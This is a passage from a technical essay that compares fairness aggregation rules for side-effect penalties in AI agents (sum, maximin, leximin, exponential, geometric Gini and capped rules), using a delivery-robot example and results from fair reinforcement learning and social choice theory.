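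The weights also become too large for a computer to represent accurately. Double-precision numbers have about 16 significant digits, enough to preserve the leximin order for 15 people with eleven loss levels. If the designer measures delays to a tenth of a minute, there are 101 levels and the limit falls to seven people. Many neural networks use single precision, which is enough for six people with eleven levels. Beyond these limits, the computer may round away the smallest losses, so the agent gets no penalty for causing them.

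### Sums of high powers

Another approximation raises each loss to a high power and adds the results. The higher the power, the more the largest loss dominates the sum. Ju and colleagues include a related family of objectives for the values that agents receive, which approaches maximin as its parameter goes to infinity.

At any fixed power, enough smaller losses still outweigh a larger one. The table shows how many.

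| Smaller loss | Number needed to outweigh one loss of 10, at power 10 | At power 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 195 |
| 8 | 10 | About 70,000 |
| 5 | 1,025 | About 10¹⁵ |

At power 50, the robot makes five residents wait 9 minutes each to spare A one minute, but it does not make 200 residents wait that long for the same gain. This is an error if the designer wants leximin. Matching leximin on a longer street takes a higher power. With whole-number losses up to 10, a power of 16 reproduces leximin's ranking for five people, and matching it for a thousand takes 66. A designer who dislikes leximin's indifference to how many people are harmed may prefer a lower power.

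The sum of powers needs one more step before it can serve as a penalty. If the designer simply scales the sum at power 50 so that a ten-minute delay gets a penalty of 10, a five-minute delay gets about 0.000000000000009. The robot could then delay everyone by five minutes with almost no penalty. Taking the 50th root of the sum fixes this, because a single loss of 5 then gets a penalty of 5. But Route 3's extra 32 minutes then add only 0.00001 to the penalty, far less than the 0.80 under steep weights. As the power rises, the root approaches the plain maximum, so the penalty stops breaking ties.

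Rounding removes the tie-breaking even sooner. When a computer adds the 50th powers in double precision and the largest loss is 10 minutes, it drops any other single loss below about 4.7 minutes. A robot could then make B wait four minutes without changing the penalty.

### When an agent needs memory or chance

All these methods have to work for an agent that makes a sequence of decisions, where what is fair now may depend on who lost out before. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which two users have so far received rewards of 10 and 0. The agent can now give them (0, 10) or (5, 5). It scores each pair as 0.8 times the smaller reward plus 0.2 times the larger.

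| Action | Score from future rewards only | Total rewards | Score from total rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give (0, 10) | 2 | (10, 10) | 10 |
| Give (5, 5) | 5 | (15, 5) | 7 |

An agent that ignores the past picks (5, 5), and one that remembers it picks (0, 10). Leximin leads to the same two choices. The remedy is to add everyone's running totals to what the agent observes. This takes a lot of computation, because five residents with totals from 0 to 10 minutes can have 161,051 combinations at every point on the street.

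Siddique and colleagues also argue that random choices can be fairer. Their examples are more informative than their theorems, which show only that policies with memory or randomness can do at least as well as policies without them. This is true by definition, since an agent can ignore its memory.

An agent needs one or the other depending on how it treats lotteries. Tossing a coin to decide who loses, as in the earlier example of Ana and Ben, lowers the largest expected loss but not the expected largest loss.

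Now suppose that bad luck has already delayed either A or B by ten minutes, and the robot has to delay one of them by another ten. A robot that remembers who was delayed can pick the other person, so that both lose 10. A robot without memory that tosses a coin will half the time pick the same person, who then loses 20, so the expected largest loss is 15. If the earlier delay was equally likely to hit either person, each person's expected loss is 10 with both robots. Over a whole run from a known starting point, the robot therefore needs only the ability to randomize if the designer compares expected losses, and only memory if the designer compares final losses.

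Final losses are also harder to optimize. Fan and colleagues proved this for the geometric mean of total rewards by turning a division problem into a sequence of decisions, in which the agent assigns indivisible items one at a time. An efficient method that always came arbitrarily close to the best policy would solve a division problem for which computer scientists believe no such method exists. The same construction covers maximin and leximin, since finding the division with the highest minimum is NP-hard, as Hartman and colleagues note, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently. Fan and colleagues' learning algorithm adds past rewards to its estimates of future ones before choosing an action. It beat simpler methods in two simulated environments, and they proved that it converges, but the hardness result rules out a guarantee that it quickly finds the best policy.

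### How fast an agent can learn a fair policy

In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) studied agents that have to learn how their environment works while trying to be fair. They measured regret, the total amount by which an agent's policies fall short of the best fair policy over T episodes. Their algorithm keeps track of all models of the environment that fit the data so far. Before each episode, it picks the most favorable one and follows the best policy for it. If that model is too optimistic, the agent finds out and corrects it.

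The bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps per episode and n the number of people.

| Objective | Regret is at most | Some problems force regret of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest expected value | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Sorted values with decreasing weights | H²S√(AT) | √(HSAT) |
| Product of expected values | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AT) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAT) |

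For the first two objectives, the bounds do not grow with the number of people. Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, T, so quadrupling T halves the average shortfall per episode. Maximin is therefore not especially hard to learn in this setting. If the designer already knows how the environment works, linear programming finds the best policy.

Leximin has no such bound because the bound requires the shortfall to be a single number. Steep weights are a special case of the second row, so the bound covers them, but it guarantees little about the people at the end of the list. With the weights for five people, a minute for the fifth person counts 1/14,641 as much as a minute for the first. If the shortfall shrinks at the rate in the bound, the agent needs about 214 million times as many episodes to guarantee the same precision for the fifth person's delay as for the first's.

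Experiments with decreasing weights are more encouraging, though none used weights that reproduce leximin. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, trained two traffic-light controllers for a simulated intersection with eight lanes. One minimized the average wait over all lanes, and the other minimized a weighted sum that gave longer waits larger weights. Over 20 runs, the second controller distributed waits much more evenly, and its average wait was only 1.5 percent longer (427.05 time steps versus 420.72). Weng notes that such weights approach leximin as the differences between them grow. Leximin ranks giving everyone 1 above giving one person 0 and everyone else 100, which Weng calls debatable.

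The 2026 work by Siddique and colleagues trains a single neural network for many sets of weights at once, so that a user can choose the weights afterwards. They compared three versions, a basic one, one with memory, and one with both memory and random choices. The tests covered three simulated problems:

- Protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, with the population density of each species as a separate objective.
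- Collecting gold, gems and stones on a five-by-five grid, where stones are worth less.
- Choosing which of seven products to advertise in an online shop.

Averaged over five training runs, the new methods had higher welfare scores than three existing methods on all three problems. The new methods were trained to maximize this score and the existing ones were not, which makes the results less impressive. In the otter problem, memory improved the score, and adding random choices improved it further. On the grid, the version with random choices had the highest welfare score because it collected more in total, even though its distribution was more uneven than the other two.

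The most useful feature for a designer of side-effect penalties is being able to choose the weights after training. With a similar network, the designer could gradually increase the weight on the largest loss and see when the robot starts making the whole street wait for A. Very steep weights would probably still be infeasible because of the precision problems described earlier.

### Building leximin out of weighted sums

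Hartman and colleagues found a way to reach leximin without optimizing a minimum. Their method needs only a solver that can maximize a weighted sum of people's values for any weights. It calls the solver repeatedly with different weights and combines the answers into a lottery whose expected values are leximin-optimal. If the solver is guaranteed to reach only a fraction α of the best weighted sum, the lottery is leximin-optimal to within the same factor.

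An earlier method, in *Leximin Approximation* (2023), approximates leximin using an approximate solver for a single objective, such as the smallest value. If the solver's approximation factor is α, the leximin factor is α²/(1 − α + α²), regardless of the number of people, so 0.9 falls to 0.89 and 0.5 to 0.33.

*Fairly Wired* applies the newer method to sharing electricity among households that each need a fixed amount of power. Deciding whether every household can have power at least half the time is NP-hard, even when each has its own line to the station. If total demand is twice the supply, the answer is yes only if the households can be split into two groups with equal demand.

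For networks without loops, *Fairly Wired* gives an algorithm that comes as close to leximin as the user wants, with a running time that grows only moderately as the accuracy rises. The solver repeatedly chooses which connected households to supply to maximize the weighted total. Leximin can give a household more power than maximin requires. Suppose three households each need 2 kilowatts, the supply is 4 kilowatts, and the second household's line runs through the first's. The second and third can never have power together, so at least one of them has power no more than half the time. Giving all three power half the time satisfies maximin, but leximin keeps the first household connected all the time because this doesn't reduce the others' time with power.

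An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can also optimize weighted sums, since the designer can add up the bystanders' value functions with any weights and train on the total. In principle, a designer could therefore train several policies with different weights and have the robot pick one at random before each run. This would achieve leximin for expected losses, but it would not guarantee how much each bystander loses in a particular run.

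The method requires nonnegative values, so the designer has to subtract each loss from some maximum. A larger maximum weakens the approximation guarantee. If the maximum is 20 minutes, a ten-minute delay has a value of 10, and a solver with a factor of 0.9 may return a value of 9, which is a delay of 11 minutes. If the maximum is 60 minutes, the same delay has a value of 50, and the solver may return 45, which is a delay of 15 minutes. Deep reinforcement learning usually has no guaranteed factor, so the designer would have to check the trained lottery against small cases with a known leximin solution.

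## Rules between the sum and maximin

Even a perfectly trained leximin agent takes Route 2, and an agent that follows the sum rule leaves Jones in the transmitter room once more than 1,000 people are watching. A designer who objects to both choices needs a rule that counts small losses but never lets them together outweigh a grave one. Such rules exist, but each violates a principle that seems harmless on its own.

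### How tiny sacrifices lead back to maximin

Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, call the two faults tyrannies. Under the tyranny of aggregation, tiny gains to enough well-off people justify a large sacrifice by the worst-off person. Under the tyranny of non-aggregation, a tiny gain to the worst-off person justifies large sacrifices by any number of others. They prove that, given a few standard conditions, anyone who rejects the tyranny of aggregation must accept maximin, and with it the tyranny of non-aggregation. For losses, the main conditions read as follows:

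- Non-aggregation: sparing a worst-hit person a large enough amount is worth a small enough extra loss to each of the least-hit people, however many there are. The condition applies only while the worst-hit person's loss stays above some high level and the others' losses stay below some lower one.
- Aggregation: the condition that leximin fails, under which large enough gains to everyone else can justify a small enough loss to one person.
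- Replication invariance: the ranking of two options stays the same if we copy every person the same number of times.
- Transfer principle: moving part of a loss from one person to someone who loses less does not make things worse, provided the second person does not end up losing more than the first.

The theorem also assumes transitivity and weak Pareto. To see how it works, suppose a designer thinks that sparing someone two minutes of a ten-minute wait is worth six seconds of anybody else's time, as long as the others wait no more than five minutes in all. That sounds modest. Now start from Route 1, with delays of (10, 0, 0, 0, 0):

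1. Copy the street 1,000 times, so that 1,000 residents wait ten minutes and 4,000 don't wait.
2. Spare one of the 1,000 two minutes and make each of the 4,000 wait six seconds. By non-aggregation, this is no worse.
3. Spread the spared resident's two minutes over all 1,000, so that each waits 9.998 minutes. By the transfer principle, this is no worse either.
4. Repeat the last two steps 49 times. The 1,000 now wait 9.9 minutes each, and the 4,000 wait five minutes each.
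5. Undo the copying. By replication invariance, (9.9, 5, 5, 5, 5) is at least as good as (10, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The designer has agreed to make four people wait five minutes each to save A six seconds. With a million copies of the street, A would save six thousandths of a second. Under weak Pareto, any option that gives everybody a slightly shorter wait than Route 1 is strictly better than Route 1, which contradicts aggregation.

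The trouble comes from asking the same people to give up time repeatedly. The neighbors on a single street give up six seconds once, for one person, but on the copied street they give up six seconds fifty times, and the benefit is spread over a thousand people who barely notice it.

Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the argument does not need the transfer principle if non-aggregation covers gains of every size. In their example, 100 people have a welfare level of 0 and 400 have a level of 200. Each step raises one poor person to 3 and takes one unit from each of the 400. After 100 steps, the poor are all at 3 and the rest have fallen to 100. For a group of five in the same proportions, this means one person gains 3 while four lose 100 each.

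They also try to avoid the contradiction with rules that depend on which options are available. One such rule minimizes the largest avoidable loss, with extra weight for people who have less. It avoids the contradiction, but removing another option can make the chosen one impermissible. Two of the three authors think a rule must never allow this, and the third disagrees.

### Totals above a threshold, averages below

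Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles*, strengthens non-aggregation by removing its two levels. For any gain to a worse-off person, there must be some small loss that any number of better-off people should accept, so long as they stay better off. This principle implies leximin when combined with anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance. Unlike Hammond equity, it requires only tiny sacrifices, but copying the population turns them into large ones.

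Dropping replication invariance therefore looks like the way out, but Sakamoto proves that it isn't enough. Suppose large gains to some fixed number of people, such as 50, can always outweigh a small loss to one. That still conflicts with non-aggregation, even without replication invariance or the transfer principle. Requiring the gains to go to a fixed share of the population, such as half, avoids the conflict. Sakamoto gives a rule that satisfies this weaker kind of aggregation. Rewritten for losses, it is

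penalty = w · (total of all losses above a threshold) + (1 − w) · (average loss)

The total counts only the part of each loss that exceeds the threshold, and w is between 0 and 1. Duplicating the population doubles the total but leaves the average unchanged, so people whose losses exceed the threshold gain priority as the population grows.

With a threshold of 60 and w = 0.1, the rule handles both the case where the sum fails and the case where maximin fails. Leaving Jones to lose 1,000 units carries a penalty of at least 0.1 × 940 = 94, while rescuing him carries a penalty of less than 0.9 however many viewers there are, because their average loss never exceeds 1. When a resident's ten minutes are weighed against nine minutes for others, nobody's loss reaches the threshold, so the rule compares averages and gives the same result as the sum rule.

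In a large population, if sparing one person α minutes above the threshold should outweigh β minutes for everyone else, the weight w must be at least about β/(α + β). With α = 10 and β = 1, the minimum is about 1/11.

Sakamoto points out that the rule still allows one person to suffer greatly for the good of the rest. With a threshold of 0 and w = 0.2, it ranks a society with one person at −100 and everyone else at 200 above one with that person at 0 and everyone else at 100. Sakamoto suggests limiting how much any person's welfare can count, but then large gains to people who are already well off count for almost nothing.

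If a side-effect penalty uses the average loss, an operator can shrink it by listing extra bystanders who lose nothing. Someone other than the operator should therefore decide who is on the list, and the designer has to scale the penalty weight λ to its length.

### From welfare to losses

Fleurbaey and Tungodden, and Sakamoto, write about welfare levels. Their mathematics also applies to losses if the baseline stays fixed, because the negative of a person's loss can serve as that person's level. Losses cannot fall below zero, so the aggregation condition does not apply to people who start with no loss, but the argument about the copied street does not require a loss below zero.

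The moral case for the transfer principle carries over less well to losses. Suppose Ana's value is 100 and Ben's is 5, and an action reduces Ana's by 10. Applied to losses, the principle implies that shifting five units of the loss to Ben makes things no worse, even though it leaves Ana with 95 and Ben with nothing. Applied to welfare, it favors shifting loss from Ben to Ana. A designer who penalizes losses therefore has less reason to accept the principle than an economist who ranks incomes.

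A designer can give up this condition. In a note, Fleurbaey and colleagues describe a ranking that meets all the others in one version of their theorem. It counts how many people fall below each of several evenly spaced thresholds, starting with the lowest, and uses a weighted total to break ties. For losses, this is close to the fix of rounding every loss before a leximin comparison. The drawback is that a more equal division can rank lower. If the designer rounds to the nearest five minutes, delays of (9, 6.9) become (10, 5). Moving 0.7 minutes from the first resident to the second gives (8.3, 7.6), which rounds to (10, 10) and so ranks lower.

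### The exponential rule

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose that an AI agent should preserve people's power, meaning their ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. They measure a person's power in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty between two outcomes has 1 bit, someone who can choose among eight has 3 bits, and someone with only one possible outcome has none. The power of a group is

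P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·Iᵢ)

Here Iᵢ is the power of person i, and the number ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the formula favors people with little power. The formula follows from these conditions:

- Only people's power matters, and not who has it. More power for anyone is better, people with the same power in both situations don't affect a comparison, and adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing. Group power must then depend on a sum in which each person contributes some function of their own power.
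- If delays make every goal count for less by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, so the function must be a straight line, a rising exponential, or an exponential that levels off.
- Moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one makes things better. This leaves only the exponential that levels off. A different condition has the same effect, namely that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another who started with equal power.
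- If one person faces two unrelated situations, their power in the two adds up. This fixes the logarithm at the front.

Heitzig and Potham derive from the formula a guarantee for a person's last choice. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gains to k others who start with 1 bit each can offset the loss, provided k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Before the change, the k + 1 people contribute (k + 1) · 2^(−ξ) to the sum, which is at most 1. Afterwards, the person left with no choice contributes 1, and the others add a positive amount however powerful they have become, so the sum rises and group power falls.

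With ξ = 2, this protects a person from being outweighed by gains to three others, but not by gains to four. The five people contribute a total of 1.25 before the change, and the sum falls below 1.25 if each of the four rises above 2 bits. Protection against gains to a million people requires a ξ of about 20.

In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) set ξ = 1, which protects a person's last choice against gains to any one other person. When people have many options, taking one of a person's k options must be offset by at least two new options for another person who has k, or at least five for someone who has 2k. In a small gridworld test, a robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way. The gridworld had only one person, so the experiment did not test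 how the formula divides power within a group.

#### Applying it to delays

The formula compares levels of power. With ξ = 1, taking a bit from someone who has 2 raises the sum sixteen times as much as taking a bit from someone who has 6. To penalize losses alone, a designer can put each person's loss in place of their missing power:

penalty = Σ (2^(ξ·ℓᵢ) − 1)

Subtracting 1 from each term makes the term zero for anyone who loses nothing. The table shows the resulting penalties for the three routes, scaled so that a single ten-minute delay always has a penalty of 10.

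| ξ per minute | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 37.1 | 31.8 | Route 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 25.0 | 20.0 | Route 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Route 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.3 | 10.6 | Route 2 |

The robot's choice changes near ξ = 2.3, where 2^ξ equals the number of residents. On a street with 100 residents, it changes near 6.6. So at any fixed ξ, adding enough neighbors makes the robot choose Route 1 again, whereas under maximin no number of neighbors does.

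The ranking approaches that of the sum rule as ξ approaches zero, and that of maximin as ξ grows. The quantity log₂(Σ 2^(ξ·ℓᵢ))/ξ is never below the largest loss and exceeds it by at most log₂(n)/ξ, where n is the number of people. For five residents and ξ = 23, this bound is about a tenth of a minute.

Every loss adds to the penalty, but small ones add little. At ξ = 0.4, the first minute of a resident's delay adds 0.21 and the tenth adds 2.58. Two delays of nine minutes outweigh one of ten, but it would take about 10¹²¹ viewers losing 1 unit each to outweigh Jones's loss of 1,000. The rule technically fails non-aggregation because enough viewers could outweigh Jones's loss, though no audience will ever be that large.

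The exponential rule can also deter harm to many people, because the penalty rises by the same amount for each further victim. In the earlier example, the agent gains 3 for each person it harms, and each victim loses 5. At ξ = 0.4, a loss of 5 adds 2 to the penalty, so any λ above 1.5 deters the harm, however many people the agent could harm. The robot still delivers by Route 1 if λ is below 2. At ξ = 1, a loss of 5 adds only 0.30, and deterring the harm would take a λ of about 10, which also stops the delivery. A λ that deters the harm and still allows the delivery exists only if ξ is below about 0.5.

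Adding the logarithm from the original formula would undo this. The ranking of the losses would stay the same, but at ξ = 0.4, with the penalty for a single loss again equal to its size, harming one person would carry a penalty of 5 and harming five a penalty of 10 instead of 25. With λ = 1, the agent would profit from harming three or more.

The main objection is that the rule depends only on differences between losses. At ξ = 0.4, two residents waiting nine minutes each counts as worse than one waiting ten, which seems sensible. But the robot would also make 4,000 residents wait half an hour each to spare one resident an hour's wait. A ξ that suits short delays therefore gives too much priority to the worst-off when delays are long.

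Exponentials also magnify errors. If the robot's estimate of a delay has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five minutes, the term 2^(ξ·ℓ) is on average 2.6 times too large at ξ = 0.4 and about 400 times too large at ξ = 1. The value of ξ also depends on the unit of time. A value of 2.3 per minute is about 0.04 per second, so a designer who switches units without adjusting ξ gets a very different rule.

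#### Moderate powers

Raising losses to a moderate power avoids the problem with long delays, because the comparison then depends on the ratio between two losses, not their difference. With fourth powers, it takes two losses of 9 to outweigh one of 10, and 17 waits of half an hour to outweigh one of an hour. Jones is protected unless the audience exceeds a trillion people.

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a related family of rules to train language models on several objectives, such as safety and helpfulness. They raise each objective's reward to a power p, take a weighted sum, and then take the p-th root. At p = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and as p falls toward minus infinity it approaches the smallest reward. Here p is at most 1 because higher rewards are better, whereas losses need powers of at least 1.

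Their training method is useful because it never optimizes the curved formula directly. The designer sets a target score, which defines a region of acceptable reward vectors. The method finds the direction from the current vector to that region and uses it to set the weights of a weighted sum. It then trains on that sum and repeats. Xiong and Singh prove that the average shortfall shrinks toward zero. As with leximin lotteries, the main requirement is being able to train on weighted sums.

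### Geometric Gini weights

Instead of bending the losses, a designer can sort them and give the largest the most weight, as generalized Gini rules do. The ordinary Gini weights for five people are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. In the geometric version, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before it. With a ratio of 1/2, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16:

| Route | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
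| Route 1 | 10 × 1 | 10 |
| Route 2 | 9 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) | 17.4 |
| Route 3 | 10 + 8 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) | 17.5 |

The robot takes Route 1, and would do so on a street of any length. It takes Route 2 only if the ratio is about 0.1 or less. Weights that fall much faster reproduce leximin when losses come in whole units, as the base-11 weights do.

Every loss adds to the penalty, but the weights total less than 2, however many people there are. A group of equal losses can therefore outweigh a single larger loss only if each is more than half its size. Two delays of nine minutes still outweigh one of ten, but no audience is large enough to outweigh the harm to Jones. Five residents who would each wait 31 minutes outweigh one who would wait an hour, but a million who would each wait 30 minutes do not.

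Because the total of the weights is limited, the penalty per victim again falls as the number of victims grows. If each victim loses 5, the penalty before multiplying by λ is 5 for one victim, 7.5 for two, and less than 10 for any number. With λ = 1 and a reward of 3 per victim, the agent profits from harming three or more. Raising λ to just under 2, the most that still permits delivery by Route 1, protects groups of up to six. With a ratio of 0.9, the weights total less than 10, and at λ = 1.9 the robot delivers by Route 1 and leaves groups of up to 30 people alone.

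The rule satisfies both aggregation and non-aggregation by violating replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate this with welfare levels of (5, 5) and (3, 10). When the worse-off person counts double, the weighted totals are 15 and 16, so the unequal option is better. If we copy both people and continue the doubling, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off, the totals are 75 and 66, so the equal option is better.

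Something similar happens to a robot that can delay either one of a street's two residents by ten minutes or both by seven. With a ratio of 1/2, the penalties are 10 and 10.5, so it delays one. If the robot serves two identical streets under a single penalty, the penalties are 15 for delaying one resident per street and 13.1 for delaying all four. The robot now delays all four, even though the options on each street are the same as before.

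In partial defense, Fleurbaey and colleagues argue that the same degree of inequality may be more alarming in a large population because more people are badly off. They still find replication invariance compelling. It seems hard to give up in the case of a delivery robot, because the company's decision to run one street or two per robot should not determine whether people wait.

People the choice does not affect can also change the result. Suppose a third resident on the street waits eight minutes either way. The penalty is now 14 for delaying one of the others by ten minutes and 13.3 for delaying both by seven, so the robot switches to delaying both. This is less clearly a fault because, as Sen's objection to leximin suggests, a rule that lets unaffected people influence a choice can take account of how much others have already given up.

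Sakamoto objects that the rule ignores most people in a large population even when the weights fall slowly. Suppose each weight is 1 percent smaller than the last, and the rule applies the weights to the square root of each person's welfare. It then ranks a population of a million people at 100 above one with one person at 90, 999 at 100, and 999,000 at 300. The higher-ranked population is better for one person by 10 and worse for 999,000 people by 200 each.

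Ordinary Gini weights avoid this because they fall in equal steps and satisfy replication invariance. But they protect the worst-hit person only about twice as strongly as the sum rule. Jones would have to wait if 1,999 people were watching, compared with 1,001 under the sum rule. Unlike geometric weights, Gini weights also become more equal when the designer lists extra bystanders who lose nothing.

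### A cap on each loss, then the smallest total

Under the simplest compromise, the robot discards every option in which any one bystander loses more than a set limit, then chooses the option with the smallest total loss from the rest. With a limit of nine minutes, only Route 2 remains, so the robot takes it. With a limit of ten, all three routes remain and it takes Route 1.

Every loss up to the cap counts in full, so two nine-minute delays outweigh one ten-minute delay if the cap is at least ten minutes. No number of permitted losses can outweigh one above the cap. This fully protects Jones, and the sum still deters large totals of smaller losses without blocking the delivery. A designer can also explain this rule to residents in one sentence, which isn't possible with ξ.

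This rule works badly for losses near the cap. With a cap of ten minutes, the robot would make a thousand residents wait ten minutes each to keep one from waiting ten minutes and one second. The rule gives up aggregation only for losses above the cap. As with the edges used for rounding, the designer can reduce this problem by setting the cap where the harm really changes.

There may also be no option that respects the cap. Heitzig and Potham mention this risk for constraints on human power, such as a ban on letting it decrease over time. A delivery robot can respect the cap by staying at its depot, but if it is already in the middle of a street, every move, including standing still, may make someone wait too long.

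A softer rule covers this case by first minimizing the total amount by which losses exceed the limit, then breaking ties by total loss. Fleurbaey and colleagues propose an equivalent rule for welfare, which first minimizes people's total shortfall from a poverty line and only then counts the welfare of anyone above it. Their rule also gives extra weight to people who have less, but the table omits this weighting.

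| Limit | Strict cap | Smallest total excess, then smallest total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | No route qualifies | Route 1 |
| 9 minutes | Route 2 | Route 2 |
| 10 minutes | Route 1 | Route 1 |

With a limit of eight minutes, Route 1 makes one resident wait two minutes over the limit, and Route 2 makes five residents each wait one minute over it. The softer rule chooses Route 2 only if the limit is between 8.75 and ten minutes. A stricter limit can lead the robot away from Route 2, where everyone waits, because it counts more of the neighbors' waiting as excessive.

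Fleurbaey and colleagues show that their version satisfies strong Pareto, transitivity, replication invariance, the transfer principle and non-aggregation. The theorem does not apply to it because it satisfies only a weaker form of aggregation, in which the people who gain must stay below the poverty line. They admit that this is controversial, since a trivial gain to one person below the line outweighs any loss to people above it, as long as nobody falls below the line.

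Uncertainty complicates both versions. A limit of six minutes on each person's expected delay would permit a coin toss over who waits ten minutes. A limit on actual delays would forbid almost every trip, because there is nearly always a small chance of a long wait. The designer has to choose how often the robot may break the limit, for example on one trip in a thousand, and check the rate in simulation.

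### The rules side by side

The table uses a ξ of 0.4, a geometric ratio of 1/2, and a cap of ten. It takes the threshold of 60 and the weight of 0.1 from the example of Sakamoto's rule. The last column shows the largest group the penalty can protect from bulk harm while the robot still delivers by Route 1, if the harm brings 3 units of reward and 5 units of loss per victim.

| Rule | Route | Does every loss count? | Losses of 9 that outweigh one of 10 | Losses of 1 that outweigh one of 1,000 | Largest group protected |
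|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | Yes, equally | 2 | 1,001 | Any size |
| Exponential | 1 | Yes, small ones very little | 2 | About 10¹²¹ | Any size |
| Sakamoto's rule | 1 | Yes, more above the threshold | 2 | No number | Any size |
| Cap, then sum | 1 | Yes, equally up to the cap | 2 | No number | Any size |
| Geometric Gini | 1 | Yes, less with each rank | 2 | No number | 6 |
| Leximin | 2 | Only to break ties | No number | No number | 6 at most |
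| Maximin | 2 | No | No number | No number | 3 |

These entries depend on the settings. A ξ of 3, a geometric ratio of 0.05 or a cap of nine minutes would each make the robot take Route 2, so judging a system requires knowing its settings as well as its formula.
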